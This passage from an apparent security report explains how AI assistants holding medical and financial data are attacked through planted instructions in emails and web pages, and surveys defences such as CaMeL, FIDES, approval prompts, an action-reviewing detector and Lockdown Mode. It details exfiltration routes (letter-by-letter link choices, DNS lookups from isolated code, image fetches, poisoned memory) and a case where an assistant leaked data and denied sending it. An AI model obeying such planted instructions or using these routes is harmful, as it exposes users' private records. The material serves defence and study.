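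In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If the user asks which new emails need an answer, the plan is to fetch the mail and write a list. The software runs only the tools in the plan, so a stranger's email cannot make it open lab results or send a message.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much keeping untrusted text from choosing actions achieves on its own. It uses the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The banking part pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed.

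A planning model can also undo this protection by writing a plan that lets untrusted text choose the tools. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Two attacks then succeeded, although the plan never changed.

Untrusted text can change the details of a step even when the plan is sensible. If the user asks the assistant to reply to a stranger's email, the plan has to include sending an email, and an instruction planted in the stranger's message could lead the assistant to include private information in the reply.

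### A reading model with no tools

Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A planner writes the steps from the user's request, without access to the emails. A reader processes the emails but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's answer by a name, such as "address", and ordinary software fills in the value when it runs the step.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, CaMeL's planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send their latest cholesterol result to the cardiologist who wrote that morning. The plan might be:

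```
mail    = read_new_mail()
address = reader("Find the cardiologist's email address", mail)
result  = get_lab_results(test="cholesterol")
send_email(to=address, body=result)
```

If the stranger's email claims to come from the cardiologist, the reader may return the stranger's address. The reader cannot call a tool or give the planner new instructions, and every step of the plan is what the user wanted. The result would still go to the stranger, so the software also has to check the data.

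### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL attaches two labels to each value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses a similar pair. In the example, the labels would be:

```
result:   readers = {user, clinic}      trust = trusted
address:  readers = {user, stranger}    trust = untrusted
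```

The lab result came from the hospital connector, and only the user and the clinic may read it. The address came from an email that anyone could have written. Before each send, the software applies a rule that combines FIDES's two basic policies:

```
allow send_email(to, body) only if
    the decision to send is trusted,
    and "to" is trusted,
    and everyone in "to" is in readers(body)
```

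The decision to send passes because the planner made it from the user's request without seeing the mail. The address fails because it is untrusted, and the stranger is also not permitted to read the result. The software therefore refuses to send the result.

When the assistant combines data, the software combines the labels:

```
readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
trust(a + b)   = trusted only if a and b are both trusted
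```

The software gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model received, so rewording the data does not remove its label. For example, if only the user may read the bank transactions, only the user may read a summary that draws on both the transactions and the lab result.

In an ordinary agent, this cautious rule would block almost every action after a single untrusted email, because everything the model wrote afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this blocking by hiding untrusted values from the planner, which chooses the next step.

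The rule would also block the real cardiologist, because her address came from an email too. The assistant could take the address from the user's contacts or the hospital's records instead. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, can find this problem before any tool runs. It works out the paths a plan could take and checks them against rules, such as one requiring a trusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of it and can write a better plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

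Labels can also protect records from a person who asks for them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a man's ex-wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from an assistant that holds it. An earlier defence told the model to check identity and consent whenever someone requested information. The paper's new attacks did not look like requests, so the model often skipped the check, and 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items leaked.

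Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, closes this gap by labelling records with their owner and checking every attempt to write or share data, regardless of the model's interpretation of the situation. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. FlowSeal still relies on a separate model to judge whether a message paraphrases a record, and they did not design it to stop prompt injection.

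### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of actions by the assistant, and let g be its effect on stored data. For any two possible states of that data, d1 and d2:

```
if    public(d1) = public(d2)
then  public(g(d1)) = public(g(d2))
```

If two people's data differ only in what is secret, the same actions produce the same public results for both. The contents of a secret therefore cannot flow directly into anything an outsider can read.

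The property does not cover what an outsider can infer from the assistant's choice of actions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book a dietitian only if their cholesterol is high. The dietitian who receives the booking learns something about the result, even if the message never mentions it. Preventing such inferences would rule out most public actions after the assistant has opened a private record.

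The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are correct, and every tool call goes through the check.
- The user's messages, the company's instructions and the descriptions of the tools are trustworthy.
- Attackers cannot observe the exchanges with the model or learn anything from timing.
- The model always gives the same output for the same input, which the proof assumes for simplicity.

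Tool descriptions can't be assumed trustworthy when a connector is malicious, because the connector's maker writes them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *PACE* for this situation. It checks each tool call just before the call runs, against permissions that come only from the user's authenticated request, so a tool's description cannot expand them. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. However, the proofs cover a stricter version of PACE than the one tested. The tested version could restore some calls that one of its two checks had blocked.

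CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still carrying a public label. A retry loop outside the tracking could also leak a secret one bit at a time.

LLMbda updates labels at every step of the program. A proof in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, shows that changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. This guarantee is stronger than explicit secrecy because it also covers what an outsider could infer from the assistant's choices. Developers must still label sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

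### How many tasks still get done

After Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. The same checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent that did not hide untrusted values, but they cut its task completion rate from 84% to 42%, averaged equally over the four areas. FIDES completed 50%, so hiding the values mainly made the checks less disruptive. These figures are for GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead in completion rate over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

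A simpler system, Progent, checks each tool's name and arguments against a set of rules but does not track where the arguments came from. Developers can add it to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require a new one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. However, that test used only one handwritten adaptive attack, and most published results for these designs come from fixed attacks, according to the paper.

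| Defence | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, figures from its developers | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL's label checks | AgentDojo banking tasks, newer models | About twice as many | 37.5% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, average of four areas | 84% | 50% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| PACE | Eight benchmarks | Undefended rate | At most 3 points lower |
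| FlowSeal | Requests from honest users | 75.9% with the best rival defence | 72.4% |

The tests differ too much to rank the defences. CaMeL's two results are far apart, probably in part because many banking tasks require the agent to act on text from a file or a transaction. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the price of running a model. In the test of Progent, the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

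None of these tests used a commercial assistant with real medical records, so the cost to a health assistant could be higher or lower.

### When the next step depends on the text

If a user asks the assistant to read the morning's mail and do whatever each message requires, a planner can't list the actions without access to the messages. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but only 5% of its office tasks.

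FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the reader's answer to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. For the morning's mail, the list might be "appointment", "request for records", "bill" and "other". If the reader chooses "request for records", the plan could have the assistant offer to send the results to the clinic already on file. The stranger could trigger an unnecessary offer but could not supply an address. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers, so their figures do not show how many more tasks this would allow.

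Garby and colleagues' LLMbda lets a plan include an explicit instruction, called an endorsement, to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. The planner writes the endorsement before any untrusted text arrives, and reviewers can find it in the program. With endorsements allowed, their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts.

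Both failures involved a request to read a file and make the payment it described, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsements blocked the attack but also blocked genuine payments described in a file. The labels show that the payment details came from a file, but they cannot show whether the bill is real.

Tasks that need repeated changes of plan are harder still. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of such tasks, including everyday work with email, banking and calendars. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks with any model tested. No attacks succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each set of tools, so missing or unsuitable rules may partly explain the failures.

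Agents that operate websites on a screen face a similar problem, because they normally look at each page before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for each situation it predicted, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

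A planted instruction could not add a step to these plans, but a false button or notice could still send the agent down the wrong branch, for instance to a malicious site. Labels help less here because a click can do almost anything, whereas a tool called "send email" has a clear purpose. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model to confirm the first one's reading of the page. Their attacks show that both checks can fail.

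### False answers and wrong labels

None of these systems checks whether an answer is true. The stranger's email could make the reader leave the cardiologist's message out of the list, or report that the clinic has a new address. The user might then send the results there themselves, with no tool call for the software to block. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm, according to Narisetty and colleagues. An assistant could reduce the risk by showing which email each statement came from, since the labels already record the source.

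Wrong labels are more dangerous because they make the software approve the transfer it should stop. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, so if the user pastes part of the stranger's email into the chat and asks what it means, the software may treat the stranger's words as the user's own. Garby and colleagues found a similar error in CaMeL, which treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserted it into a longer text.

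A saved memory can also lose its labels. If the assistant loads the false address for the cardiologist from memory without its labels, the address could count as trusted and as belonging to the clinic, and sending to it would pass every test in the rule.

Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets one label removes the protection without warning. For health and financial records, it would be safer to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and readable only by the user. A missing label would then cause a refusal that the user notices, and the developer could add the label.

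## Checks before information leaves the assistant

Suppose every earlier defence has failed, and the model has followed the instructions in the stranger's email and written a tool call to send out the lab results in its context. The user may still get a chance to refuse the transfer, and the software around the model may still block the route. Approval depends on the user noticing something odd in the middle of another task. Blocking the route doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it also stops transfers the user wants.

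### From asking every time to "Allow low-risk actions"

In July 2026, OpenAI launched Health with a cautious default. ChatGPT asked before using connected records in a reply, and the user could approve each request or choose to always allow access, which turned the prompts off. By December there were four settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines them for plugins in general:

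| Setting | Reading the user's information | Making changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | No prompt if ChatGPT rates the action as low-risk | The same, but ChatGPT may ask about or refuse a riskier action |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No additional prompt |

The default is now "Allow low-risk actions". The definition does not specify which actions are low-risk, but reading a lab result to improve an answer very probably counts.

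In the running example, the July default could have exposed the attack early, because the user had asked only which emails needed an answer and a prompt about medical records would have looked out of place. Under the new default, the model can probably read the lab results without a prompt, so the user would see no sign of the attack until the model tried to send them. But the July default would also have prompted people before every dinner suggestion that took account of a nut allergy. This would soon have annoyed them, and many would have chosen to always allow access.

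Health also follows the user's general plugin setting unless the user changes it for Health. Someone who chose "Allow all actions" to stop a calendar plugin from interrupting them may therefore have unknowingly applied that setting to their medical records.

Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, OpenAI checks that the sharing matches the user's request. For some sensitive actions, ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm. OpenAI's example is sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. According to OpenAI's guide for workplace administrators, *Beheerdersinstellingen beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*, the permission settings do not override its other safety protections. "Allow all actions" should therefore not switch off the check on sharing.

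The check should easily catch the stranger's email, because a request to list emails does not require sending lab results to anyone. OpenAI tests its safeguards with dedicated attack exercises but gives no figures for how often the safeguards miss a leak or block a transfer the user wanted.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

The most detailed public figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

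Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic also ran an experiment, for which an outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

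Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, which might explain part of the fall.

The result may not fully apply to health records. The testers were in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own diagnosis. "Send your blood results to this address" is also much easier to understand than a line of code. But the testers were professionals looking at commands in their own field, and most still missed a clear danger.

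People also switch permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those who rejected plans probably wanted a better plan rather than a safer one. Even so, users seem likely to give more attention to a few prompts about important decisions than to dozens about routine steps.

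### Letting software approve instead

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a detector reviews each proposed action and replaces most prompts. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding a human reviewer behind the detector would have helped very little.

The detector receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including the emails or pages the agent has read and the agent's own explanations, so a stranger's instructions or a deceived model's justifications can't influence the detector. In the running example, the detector would receive the user's request to list emails and a call that sends lab results to an outside address, and it could block the call without access to what the stranger wrote.

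Removing the emails means the detector cannot trace where a value in a tool call came from. If the cardiologist's address came from the stranger's false notice about the clinic, a call that sends results there would still match the user's request, though the data labels described earlier would catch the call.

In tests of an early version, the detector missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. OpenAI's check on sharing requires a similar judgement about what a request covers, so it may well make similar mistakes.

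Anthropic later gave the detector more information about its surroundings, and the detector's miss rate on attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published figures cover only Claude Code, so they do not measure how well the detector judges a transfer of medical records.

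Both companies have thus moved from user approval towards software checks. For reading records and other routine steps, this is probably an improvement, because people approve almost everything. For sending a medical history to a new recipient, it makes sense to use both a software check and a user prompt. Such transfers are rare enough that users would not get into the habit of approving them automatically, and the user may have information the software lacks, such as who their cardiologist is.

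### What a useful prompt contains

A prompt that reads "Allow ChatGPT to use Gmail?" gives the user almost nothing to judge. To refuse the stranger, the user needs to know which data would leave, who would receive it, and where the request came from. An invented example:

```
Send an email?
Data:       12 lab results, 2016 to 2026
Recipient:  records@clinic-results.example  (you have never written to this address)
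Requested:  in an email that arrived today, not by you
```

The last line is the most useful here. A user who saw only the first two might assume the assistant is handling something the clinic needs. The third shows that the user never asked for it, and that line should ideally link to the email.

OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard aims to detect when a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. When a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to an outside service through an approved integration, a dialog shows the destination and the data.

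Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the tool call. If the model writes them and the stranger has deceived it, it may put "your cardiologist" where the real address belongs. The software also has to show accurately how much data would be sent, since "lab results" could mean one cholesterol test or ten years of history.

Some actions are better blocked outright than left to the user's approval. Claude for Chrome cannot make purchases, execute trades or permanently delete files, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, so a user cannot authorise these actions with a careless click. In Claude Code's auto mode, the detector should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A health assistant could likewise be barred from sending a full medical history, so that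 the user has to send it themselves.

### Web addresses that carry data

A prompt can't help if the software does not recognise that data is leaving. In the running example, the email tool is the obvious outbound route, but a stranger can also use a web address. When a browser or assistant requests a page, the website receives the full address, which can contain extra text. If a planted instruction makes the model add a diagnosis to the address, the site's owner can read the diagnosis in the server's records. Loading an image can send data the same way, and it can happen in the background without a click.

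Checking an assistant's replies can miss private data that leaves through its network requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small open model summarise web pages containing planted instructions. In 480 runs, the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time, and checks on its output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Because the model was small and the researchers had placed the secrets directly in its context, the 89% rate is weak evidence about commercial assistants. Controls on network traffic, such as restricting which sites the agent could reach, worked considerably better than defences in the prompt, and this finding applies more generally.

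A list of trusted sites is the simplest such control, but a trusted site may forward the request to another site or accept data from anyone. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration of the second problem in Superhuman, an email app. In a case very close to the running example, a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one message made the assistant pass on the contents of dozens of others, including medical and financial ones. Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts online forms, and an outsider's form could store whatever the image request contained. Superhuman issued a fix. Salesforce, which sells business software, had left an expired domain on its list, and researchers registered it. The company corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

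OpenAI instead checks the exact address of a link or image before ChatGPT loads it automatically. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. An address already in that index is unlikely to contain a particular user's diagnosis, so ChatGPT can load it. If the address is not in the index, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

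This rule took a long time to arrive. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says its author reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft blocked such images in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including its Mac and iPhone apps. The rule protects users only where developers have built it in, so every new app or feature can reopen the gap.

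Other companies' software can also reopen this route for data to leave. Some messaging apps automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor, a security company, found that when a user talks to an agent through such an app, a link in the agent's reply can send data out as soon as the reply appears, even if the user never clicks it. Turning off link previews in those chats prevents this.

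### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware showed how much the exact wording of a link rule matters. Its researchers had earlier found ShadowLeak, a flaw that made ChatGPT's research agent attach mailbox data to a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from modifying links, so it could open them only exactly as it found them.

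Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a gap that remained despite the rule against ChatGPT altering links. An email could supply a set of complete links, each standing for a single character, and ChatGPT could spell out private data by choosing which ones to open. This did not break the rule because ChatGPT opened the links unchanged. The user only had to ask for help with their mail. Because OpenAI's servers made the requests, the data could leave before the user saw anything.

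Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 81 days later. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026). An earlier rule already limited what ChatGPT could write into a link.

The new rule makes such a leak much harder but not impossible. Embrace The Red points out that the owner of a large website may already have enough pages in the index to represent every letter, a weakness OpenAI also acknowledges. The blog suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address twice in one session, which would disrupt any scheme that has to repeat letters. A shorter message could still get out, since opening one page instead of another is enough to reveal whether a test was positive.

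Anthropic closed a similar gap in 2026. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. A researcher built a site where Claude spelled out a user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. Willison reported in July that Anthropic had stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages. Claude also can't follow a useful link on a hospital's website now unless the user pastes it in or a search finds it.

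The second part of ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still use a connector after using memory. A shared file could therefore plant a standing instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email in later chats. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. A link rule would not prevent this, because no data has to leave the assistant.

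### A name lookup from isolated code

ChatGPT can write and run code, for instance to chart a year of blood pressure readings. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. This is a sensible precaution because code can transfer data in far more ways than a link can.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an outbound route that OpenAI had left open. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's name to get a numerical address. ChatGPT's container blocked the connection but permitted the lookup. Lookups pass from server to server until they reach one that the name's owner controls, so private data placed in the name can reach that owner without any connection to the site.

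The researchers demonstrated this with a custom version of ChatGPT acting as a "personal doctor". A user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms, and asked for an interpretation. The assistant gave one, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. The user saw no approval prompt, and the assistant denied having sent anything.

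Prompts failed here because the system did not treat the lookup as a transfer. The model operated as if the container could not send data out, so nothing triggered a refusal or a question to the user. The demonstration also shows that a leak need not include the document itself. A one-sentence assessment with a name attached may do more damage than a page of raw numbers, and it can be sent through a channel that carries much less data.

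The maker of a custom ChatGPT officially has no access to users' conversations with it, but this flaw would have let a maker collect them. An outsider could also have used the same channel to send commands to the container. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Other developers can guard against similar flaws by blocking name lookups along with other outbound traffic, or by answering them from a short internal list.

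### ReLeak and the three exits from Copilot

Blocking one data-leak route at a time doesn't protect against routes that new features add. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated this on December 3, 2026, by disclosing three ways to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant, separate from Copilot Health, but it combines email with private files much as a consumer assistant does.

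All three attacks began with an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, who describes the exits:

| Exit | How data left | Microsoft's fix |
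| --- | --- | --- |
| Image in a reply | Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image and passed on the data in its address | November 15 |
| Saved Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | Background software later processed the file, which contained a link carrying data | November 11 |
| Python code | The code got past the network block on its isolated environment | September 17 |

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20 and knows of no real attack that used them. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block on the code environment was a documented protection, so customers had reason to rely on it.

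The image and file exits both used Microsoft's own services. A filter for connections from Copilot to unknown sites could miss a request that Bing makes on Copilot's behalf. A check run when Copilot replies would also miss the saved file, because the data left after the reply. Earlier in the year, Bing was a weak point in SearchLeak, a chain of flaws that could expose a user's mailbox and files after one click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that Microsoft patched SearchLeak.

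Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, could email its user without approval. Willison describes how such a message could contain images from outside websites, and opening it would send data to those sites. Low-risk actions are therefore hard to identify, since even a message that goes only to the account holder can leak data. An agent's messages to its own user should either not load outside images or go through the same checks as any other outgoing email.

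### What Lockdown Mode costs

Instead of repairing routes one by one, a provider can shut most of them together. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The restrictions are deterministic, meaning that software applies them every time regardless of what the model has read or decided. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the effects:

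| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | Only cached pages, which may be out of date |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access, even with the user's approval |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but ChatGPT can still use files the user uploads |
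| Plugins on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Finances and shopping agents | Unavailable |
| Memory, uploads, shared conversations and image generation | Unchanged |

With cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI already holds, so no request reaches the live site. If a planted instruction makes the model add a user's diagnosis to a web address, the site's owner never receives it. Allergy advice from a cached page will usually be fine, but a drug recall announced that morning may be missing.

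OpenAI does not give a separate reason for excluding Finances, but it is probably because Finances depends on live links to Plaid and Experian, and Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services on personal accounts. This does more than stop data from leaving, because those links mainly bring data in. OpenAI tells workplaces that reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to one, but warns that reading still supplies private data that an attacker may want. A workplace administrator can weigh that risk and allow a particular app or action, whereas a personal user has to choose between Lockdown Mode and Finances.

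OpenAI names Finances but not Health, so it is unclear whether connected medical records remain available. Either way, the assistant in the running example could not send the cardiologist the blood results, and it probably could not read the morning's mail, because that normally requires live access to the mailbox. It could still explain a discharge letter that the user uploads, with far less risk that a hidden instruction in the letter would make it send the contents elsewhere.

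That hidden line could still make the explanation wrong, because Lockdown Mode does not stop the model from following planted instructions. It also leaves memory on, so ChatGPT could save a false address in a locked chat and use it later in an unlocked one. The mode does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leave, because an enabled app, an unexpected combination of features or a new technique might still let it out.

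In February, OpenAI said that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and that it suits a small group, such as executives at prominent organisations. Few people would accept these losses every day. But someone who has connected their hospital, bank and email accounts also has data worth stealing, and might reasonably turn the mode on while working through medical letters.

A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes the setting more convenient. An email cannot turn it off directly, but it could lead the assistant to tell the user that the task will not work while Lockdown Mode is on. The protection would then depend on whether the user asks why.

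## Measuring how much harder an attack has become

OpenAI launched its dots agents on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time in one test and 8.5% in another. Both figures can be right because the second test used different attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts. A user needs to know what each figure measures to judge how well Astra would resist the stranger's email.

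### From one attempt to many

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach their goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that they all fail. With p at 1%, one email will probably fail, but 100 emails have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If a better defence cuts p to 0.1%, the chance over 100 emails falls to about 10%, although the stranger can restore it to 63% by sending 1,000. A tenfold fall in the success rate therefore makes the attacker send about ten times as many emails for the same odds. This is a strong deterrent to a casual attacker but a weaker one to an attacker who can automate the work.

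Real attempts are not independent. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, a single attempt succeeded in 4.7% of cases, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 63%, whereas the formula predicts 99%. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If the assistants of 100 users obey a planted instruction 1% of the time on average, each assistant might obey 1% of the time, or one might always obey and the other 99 never. After 100 attempts on each user, about 63 users would have lost data in the first case and one in the second.

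Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who revises an email after each failure may do much better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. Testers should therefore make the k attempts and report the results, because a figure calculated from the single-attempt rate could be too high or too low.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use, to estimate the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. Averaged over the scenarios, this chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. In OpenAI's own test, the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an 18-fold improvement. The two tests used different attacks and counted success differently, so neither factor alone establishes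 how much harder Astra is to attack.

### One page and a million readers

An attacker could email malicious instructions to one user 100 times, or put them on a web page that a million users' assistants read. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the emails have a 63% chance of exposing that user's records. The web page has only a 1% chance of exposing any given user's records, but on average it would expose the records of 10,000 people.

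That average is a poor prediction because all the assistants read the same text and many run on the same model. The page could work on hundreds of thousands of people if it exploits a weakness in that model, or on almost nobody if it doesn't. The attacker can test the page on their own account first and publish only a version that works.

A limit on attempts per user does not help here, since each user may encounter the page only once. But a provider can recognise a widely repeated text more easily than 100 different emails, and one fix can protect every reader. Testing only repeated attempts on one user misses this risk, so testers should also try the same attack on many accounts with different configurations.

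### When an attempt pays

An attacker who wants money has to weigh the cost of an attempt against what it is likely to earn. An attempt pays when:

```
p × value of the data > cost of the attempt
```

Suppose, with invented figures, that one person's records are worth $200 to the stranger and each email costs $0.10 to prepare and send. The break-even success rate is 0.10 / 200, or 0.05%, so the stranger profits if more than one email in 2,000 works. If the stranger did as well as the attacker in OpenAI's test, the improvement in Astra would cut the average return on an email from about $7.50 to $0.42, which is still about four times what the email costs.

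Other defences can make the attack unprofitable by changing the other two terms:

| Defence | Value of a success | Cost per attempt | Break-even rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of those below | $200 | $0.10 | 0.05% |
| Smaller exposure: a success yields one lab result | $5 | $0.10 | 2% |
| Rate limit: ten emails per sending address, and a new address costs $2 | $200 | $0.30 | 0.15% |
| Detection: 2% of attempts lead the provider to block an attack that cost $50 to develop | $200 | $1.10 | 0.55% |
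| All three | $5 | $1.30 | 26% |

Reducing exposure has the largest effect in this example, and it works even if the provider never notices the attack. Rate limits also reduce k, which matters most when the attacker needs many attempts to find a version that works. OpenAI already acts against accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous biological or cyber help, and may apply stricter refusals, restrict their access or ban them. Similar measures against people who practise stealing data on their own accounts would make it harder for them to practise.

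An attacker can profit much more easily when the attack is a web page. If the page costs $50 to write and nothing for each extra reader, one theft worth $200 more than covers the cost, however many assistants ignore the page. Raising the cost of each attempt then achieves little. Limiting what each theft exposes and finding the page quickly are more useful.

Some attackers don't care about the market price of stolen data. A former partner who wants to see one particular diagnosis may spend weeks trying to get it, and no break-even calculation based on that price would predict this.

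### Testing with an attacker who adapts

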